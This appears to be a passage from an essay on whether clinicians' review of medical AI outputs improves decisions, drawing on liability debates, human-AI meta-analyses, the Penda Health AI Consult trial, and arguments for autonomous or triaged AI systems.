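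Courts have set few precedents so far. Sánchez cites a September 2026 article reporting that the body handling negligence claims against England's National Health Service had received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. The article advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and to give a better reason than that the software produced it.

In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), Christopher Myers, a professor at Johns Hopkins, says the way hospitals introduce AI can put "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians". Doctors are supposed to know when to rely on the software and when to overrule it, and people tend to hold them more responsible than the vendor or the hospital. Bettelheim reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients.

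A liability shield could make it easier for doctors to overrule the software, if it also protected those who did so and were wrong. But if it protected only those who followed the software, it would give doctors one more reason to accept the output. It could also weaken the sense of accountability that Dratsch thinks keeps people alert.

### Rejecting good advice and ignoring alerts

Doctors also reject advice they should have taken. In the first block of the heart-sound study, participants got 81% right, but they would have got 90% right by copying the software. The same participants trusted the software too much when it performed badly.

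Medical Economics describes an essay in *JAMA* on "algorithm aversion", the tendency to distrust and override algorithmic advice even after being told that it is more accurate. About three quarters of studies on the subject have found it, and the effect is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. This may partly explain why very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than their juniors did. Paying less attention to the software limits the harm from its errors, but may also reduce the benefit of its correct advice.

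*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, mentions studies in which clinicians lost a great deal of trust in a system after seeing it make errors, even though it was performing as well as expected. Software that is 96% accurate will be wrong in about four of every 100 cases, so a doctor who stops relying on it after the second mistake loses a lot of good advice.

Repeated alerts produce the same fault. Staff who hear too many false alarms stop responding to them, which is known as alert fatigue. Hundreds of American hospitals installed Epic's sepsis model before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers later tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, about 88% of its alerts were false, so a nurse who dismissed every alert would usually have been right. If she spent five minutes checking each one, she would need about 42 minutes to find one patient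 with sepsis. That may be worthwhile because sepsis can be fatal, but she also has other patients to look after.

The model also missed two thirds of sepsis cases. Telling nurses to be more skeptical of it might stop them from being reassured when there is no alert, but it would also make them even more likely to dismiss the one alert in eight that was correct.

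## Whether a clinician's review makes decisions better

A reviewer who corrects some wrong outputs will also spoil some right ones. The fourth premise of human review is that her changes make decisions better on the whole. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of those errors she corrects, and s the share of right outputs she changes to wrong ones. Then:

Net gain in accuracy = ec − (1 − e)s

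The next table applies this to 1,000 outputs and a reviewer who corrects 40% of errors and spoils 5% of right outputs.

| Algorithm's error rate | Errors corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 40 | +4.0 points |
| 10% | 40 | 45 | −0.5 points |
| 2% | 8 | 49 | −4.1 points |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. Her review helps if the algorithm's error rate is above s / (c + s), or about 11%, and does harm if it is lower. So a hospital that replaces its software with a better version may also need to reconsider the review.

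As an algorithm improves, the share of its errors that a reviewer corrects would probably change, and so would the share of its right outputs that she makes wrong. The remaining errors may be harder to spot, so she would correct a smaller share of them. If she comes to trust the software, she will override it less and so spoil fewer right outputs. With an error rate of 2%, a reviewer who still corrects 40% of errors would have to spoil fewer than about 0.8% of right outputs to reduce the total number of errors.

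Review raises accuracy only if more overrides turn a wrong output into a right one than the reverse. In the middle row, 40 of the 85 overrides that did one or the other were corrections (47%). In the bottom row, 8 of 57 were (14%). A hospital can count both kinds of override without knowing all three numbers if it records overrides and later looks up what happened to the patients.

The sum measures only accuracy, and it treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the 40 corrections in the middle row caught missed cancers and the 45 spoiled outputs led to needless biopsies, most patients would want the reviewer to stay. The sum also doesn't show who benefits, since the corrections could go mostly to men and the spoiled outputs mostly to women. And it doesn't count the times the reviewer changes a correct but cruel sentence.

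### Clinicians, algorithms and both together

To find out whether review helps, researchers have to measure how well the person does alone, how well the AI does alone and how well they do together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that did this, from 2020 to mid-2023, in medicine and other fields. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

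The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's own. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, which is close to how human review works.

One team used the same design for several tasks, two of which show the split clearly.

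| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

The AI was wrong 27% of the time in both tasks. With the birds, people raised accuracy by 17 points, so they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. With the hotel reviews, they lowered it by 4 points. If they corrected, say, 20% of the AI's errors, they must also have changed about 13% of its right answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI, which fits both results.

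*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a well-known trial from the same period by Goh and colleagues, gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. Some could consult GPT-4 as they saw fit, though they weren't reviewing a finished answer from it. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for those who had only their usual reference sources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a secondary analysis, GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians gained very little from access to a model that did much better on these cases than they did. They may have written poor prompts, or stuck to their first impressions and dismissed suggestions that contradicted them, but Sánchez points out that nobody tested these explanations.

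GPT-4 is now old, and most of the AI in the 2024 meta-analysis was older. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the meta-analysis in October 2026 for generative AI, with 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. The results were similar. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35.

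Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task than when both did all of it. They also improved more on the performance of people alone when the AI gave explanations, which had made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. These are correlations across very different experiments, and only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

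Explanations of a model's recommendations may help physicians only if they are detailed and accurate. Price (2024), in *Comment on Chapters 1 and 4*, describes work by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Chiara Farronato on this question. Physicians did worse than the model alone when they got a little accurate information about its recommendations, better when they got a lot, and worse again when they got a lot that was only partly accurate.

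Medical studies show a similar pattern. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, analyzed 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that the pair rarely gets the full benefit of both. A June 2026 review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, appears much more favorable, because 121 of its 140 studies (86%) reported positive results for people working with AI. But many of those results are about speed or whether users liked the system, and the usual comparison is with clinicians who had no AI. Such results can help a hospital decide whether to buy the software, but not whether the software needs a reviewer.

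Of the 67 diagnostic studies in the review that compared clinicians with and without AI, only 36 also reported how the AI did alone, so the other 31 could not have shown that clinicians using AI did worse than the AI by itself. Only four of the 26 studies on treatment decisions judged success by what happened to patients. The review also found that researchers often discuss accountability and safety but rarely test them. It found that checking outputs, settling disagreements and writing down reasons create "hidden work" that measures of speed leave out.

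### An AI that checks the clinician

At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, an AI checks the clinician's work, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Penda's clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own, examine the patient and type their notes. An LLM tool called AI Consult reads the notes during the visit and raises an alert if it finds a problem. The officer can accept the advice, adapt it or ignore it.

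Michigan Public (2026) describes a visit in which the tool prompted an officer named Njeri to listen to an infant's heart. She heard a whoosh that suggested a defect, and a specialist confirmed it. Njeri said that without the prompt, the child would have gone home.

According to Devex, an earlier study by OpenAI and Penda covered nearly 40,000 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested in a randomized trial whether patients did better. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, which ran on GPT-4o, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

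Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't establish a benefit. (The adjustment probably reverses the direction because the groups drew on different clinics. One clinic supplied 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the other.)

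The officers' work improved. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits and found that the odds of an appropriate diagnosis and of an appropriate treatment plan were each about 1.7 times as high in the AI group as in the comparison group. The tool cost about four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents.

Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 of the most serious alerts. The experts rated 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the officers' response unjustified in 716 cases. The officers rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases, so in at least 484 of the 716 they had followed it to some extent, though presumably not far enough. Officers may have had reasons they didn't record. But if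 the experts are right, the main problem was that officers resisted good advice, which is the opposite of automation bias.

Having the AI do the checking has some clear advantages. The software checks every note equally thoroughly at any hour, and a false alert makes a decision worse only if the officer accepts it. The officer still talks to the patient, so she can notice when a decision doesn't suit the patient or say something kind. AI Consult mainly guards against errors, and it can use only what the officer has typed.

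The trial also shows how hard it is to prove that any form of checking helps patients. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does. The researchers would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in hospital admissions and deaths. A hospital trying to prove that its human reviewers save lives would have the same problem.

### The argument that reviewers will make AI worse

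In August 2026 *JAMA* published the boldest case against relying on review, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* by Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser, and three coauthors. Their argument has three steps:

1. AI alone is, or soon will be, better than physicians at taking a history, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing by the guidelines and managing chronic disease.
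2. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together.
3. So a physician who is there to correct the AI's mistakes will probably make its results worse.

If they are right, a law that requires a physician to check every output will eventually make decisions less accurate, as in the bottom row of the first table.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites studies in which AI diagnosed cases more accurately than physicians. In one, OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. In another, a Microsoft system was correct about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases, but the physicians were not allowed to consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The essay acknowledges that most of its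 evidence comes from simulations. The physician Prasad calls it "foundationally weak" and criticizes its heavy reliance on a study with six written cases.

Written cases make the AI look better than it would in a clinic, because someone has already examined the patient, decided which facts matter and typed them up. In a clinic, the diagnosis may depend on a fact nobody has asked about. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, compares such tests to licensing exams, because they isolate a kind of reasoning that people thought only experts could do, without covering the breadth of practice. That seems fair, and it allows that the AI is better at the reasoning.

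Step 2 is well supported as a claim about averages. But it describes experiments in which people could overrule the AI on every case, and the same research suggests that dividing the work gives better results. An AI could be better than doctors overall and still benefit from a doctor who steps in only for certain cases or questions. The word "consistently" also has to apply to the hospital in question. The pneumonia model that learned to recognize the hospitals in its training data looked excellent there and was much worse in Indiana.

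The essay is almost entirely about errors. It argues for AI based on accuracy and adherence to guidelines, so it gives little reason to think that a patient who refuses blood transfusions or dreads numbers would be better off without a doctor. Two of its authors also have a financial interest in AI. Neal Khosla runs the AI company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. This is a reason to check their evidence, which others can do because it consists of published studies.

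The American Medical Association takes the opposite view. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that he didn't think "simply performing a diagnostic test" was the practice of medicine. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the essay's argument. If software performs the test better when nobody overrules it, a doctor can leave the result alone and still do everything else that medicine involves.

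### What would stay with the doctor

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard, both physicians, accept that AI can match or beat doctors at some diagnoses, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). But they argue that deciding what to do next has no single correct answer, because it means choosing which risks a particular patient should take. "Deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine," they write. Trials mostly enroll people unlike many real patients, who may have several diseases at once, live in difficult circumstances or want something that the trial didn't measure.

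This argument concerns poor fit, and it applies to much more than the rare broken leg. The formula for net gain could mislead for the same reason. If a doctor replaces the textbook treatment with one the patient prefers, a researcher who scores decisions against the textbook will count the change as a spoiled output.

Doctors do not always do this weighing well. In the studies with actors posing as patients, they often missed the fact about the patient's life that should have changed the plan. AI may also be able to help. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a randomized trial in which 92 physicians answered questions about treatment that had no clear right answer. Those who could use GPT-4 scored higher than those with only their usual resources. However, the trial used written cases, and experts had decided in advance what a good answer should contain, so it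 provides little evidence about fitting a plan to a patient with unusual wishes.

Parsons and Rodman also argue that owning a decision affects how a clinician makes it. They say a clinician who will have to answer for the result weighs options differently from "a system with nothing to lose", and one who expects to see the patient again also considers how to preserve their relationship. They add that clinicians own a decision only if they still reason about it. By that standard, a doctor who signs whatever the software produces would not own the decision.

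Making clinicians accountable for a decision doesn't always improve it. The mock jurors' verdicts, for example, give radiologists a reason to accept AI flags they believe are wrong. Accountability seems most useful where patients can hold a doctor to what they asked for, and less useful where the doctor mainly fears a lawsuit.

### Responsibility without control

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, *The BMJ*, 2026) argues against making doctors answer for the software at all. It describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule with ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have unnecessary and possibly harmful procedures. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the tool then turns out to be right, the delay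 harms the patient and the doctor may be liable.

In their view, this kind of review moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. The doctor becomes the final guarantor of a system she didn't build and can't inspect, when she already has no time or attention to spare. Their main example is a possible error, but they also point out that reviewers are expected to interpret outputs in light of each patient's clinical, cultural and moral situation, which is a matter of fit.

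In a *Lancet* viewpoint excerpted by Pakenham-Walsh (2026), Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues focus more on bias. They call human review "symbolic reassurance" and argue that AI can spread existing inequalities on a scale that no individual doctor can check. They are particularly worried about harms to people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group, such as older Black women. A single reviewer is unlikely to notice these harms, and even an audit that compares women with men and Black patients with white patients could miss them.

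They propose giving communities the authority to suspend harmful systems, shifting liability to the organizations that design and deploy them, and having clinicians treat AI output as one source of advice among several. The liability proposal follows most directly from the problem. An institution can run audits, change a threshold or stop using a product, and it has more reason to do so if it pays for the harm. It is harder to decide what remains the doctor's fault. If she ignores an obvious warning, few patients would accept that only the hospital is to blame.

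### What a reviewer needs

Other critics would keep the reviewer but insist on better support for her. According to Duke Health's *Comment*, Davy van de Sande and colleagues say oversight is meaningful only if the clinician knows the system, has time to assess its outputs, has the authority to challenge them and can intervene in practice. They want hospitals to plan for this from when they buy a system until they retire it.

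*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that the clinician must be able to see the underlying clinical information and to work safely when the system is down. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* says hospitals should specify who reviews which decisions, when, with what information, and how they record the review. It warns that without these details, human review can satisfy the rules without much reducing the algorithm's influence.

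Knowledge of the system helps the reviewer notice a failure, and time, authority and the means to intervene help her act on it. These conditions are a good reason to expect a higher c, though flawed advice misled even the trained, unhurried physicians in the trial with planted GPT-4o errors. The conditions don't guarantee a lower s, because a doctor with plenty of time and authority can still overrule a correct output.

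Having enough time and knowing how the system works help a clinician most in catching errors and poor fit. A clinician couldn't detect bias from one chart, even with unlimited time, and would have to learn of it from an audit. To catch unkindness, knowing the patient matters more than knowing how the system works.

In the 2024 comment, Price starts by asking what the reviewer is for. Price notes that designers probably want the reviewer to raise accuracy, whereas a patient may want a doctor who puts that patient first, whatever the effect on the system's overall results. Another patient may want a human to decide for the sake of dignity, and doctors may want to stay in charge to protect their jobs and standing. These aims can conflict without anyone noticing. A radiologist told to minimize errors across all patients should defer to good software most of the time, but one told to be each patient's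 advocate perhaps shouldn't.

In The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), Price advises, for the short term, giving clinicians clear and limited tasks, with training and continuing support. Of these authors, Price comes closest to considering the full range of failures, because those tasks can involve kindness as well as accuracy.

### Systems that work without case-by-case review

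Improving reviewers' working conditions can't help where there is no reviewer. Price told Michigan Law that if a tool does an ophthalmologist's job but needs an ophthalmologist to double-check it, "you just lost the value of the tool." Such a tool gives a small benefit to people who already have a specialist and none to people who don't.

Price's example of the alternative is IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. A primary care clinic worker photographs the patient's eyes, and the software gives the result without a specialist. In the trial that led to its FDA authorization in 2018, it detected 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others. The software rejects photographs that are too poor to read. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist, who will discover most false alarms, but a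 patient the software misses has to rely on the next screening.

Another example from the *JAMA* essay is a 2023 randomized trial in which some patients with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. They reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients receiving ordinary care. Adjusting insulin suits automation because each blood sugar reading soon shows whether the last change was right. The trial measured how quickly patients reached a good dose, not whether their health was better years later.

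Utah allows a chatbot from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* argues that medicine is unprepared for systems that act on their own, because the usual approach to safety assumes that a human checks what the software suggests. A doctor who renews a prescription may also notice that the patient has become dizzy or no longer needs the drug, but the chatbot can find this out only by asking.

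In an intermediate design, the software decides the clear cases and sends the doubtful ones to a person. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes a hypothetical system of this kind for prostate MRI scans. The system rules out cancer only when its confidence is high, and sends uncertain scans to a radiologist. Staff can override it, for example if a scan is blurred, and the hospital monitors it more strictly than it would an ordinary tool.

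The formula shows why this could work. Suppose the reviewer from the first table checks an algorithm that makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs, and 80 of those errors are among its 200 least certain outputs. If she reviews only those 200, she corrects 32 errors and spoils 6 right outputs, a gain of 2.6 points. Reviewing all 1,000 would lose half a point and take five times as much work.

The algorithm made the other 20 errors with confidence, and nobody looks at them. Toma and Yusupov also object that if software takes all the easy cases, clinicians are left with only the hardest ones and lose the practice that would have prepared them for these. c would then fall over the years, which the calculation doesn't account for. A hospital could counter this by mixing some easy cases into the radiologist's list, but that would use up some of the time it had saved.

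In the longer term, Price wants the FDA and medical organizations to test AI with as little help from clinicians as possible, to learn how it performs in a clinic with no expert. Price also wants experts to check random samples of a product's outputs after it is on the market. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on evaluating generative AI devices much as examiners evaluate physicians, Axios reports.

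Suppose a hospital produces 10,000 outputs a month. Reviewing each one for 30 seconds would take a clinician 83 hours, and she might not catch much. An expert could instead spend ten minutes on each of 300 randomly chosen outputs, which would take 50 hours. If the expert finds no errors, the hospital can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the outputs are wrong. Spot checks like this measure errors well, and with larger samples from each group of patients they can measure bias too. But an expert who reads a chart weeks later may not be able to tell that the advice didn't suit the patient.

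The checks have to continue, because performance changes even when the software doesn't. *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (Price, 2026) gives the example of sepsis models that became much less accurate when the coronavirus pandemic changed who was in the hospital. Hospitals also have little to compare their results with. Performance by sex had been reported for fewer than a third of the 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by August 2024, and performance by age for fewer than a quarter.

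Price points out that the FDA's reporting system focuses on injuries to individual patients and mostly misses AI that performs worse for one group or fits poorly with how a hospital works. Yet among the problems that companies and hospitals have reported, those involving how people used the AI were four times as likely to harm patients as technical faults. So even where no one reviews individual outputs, a hospital has to monitor how its staff and patients use them.
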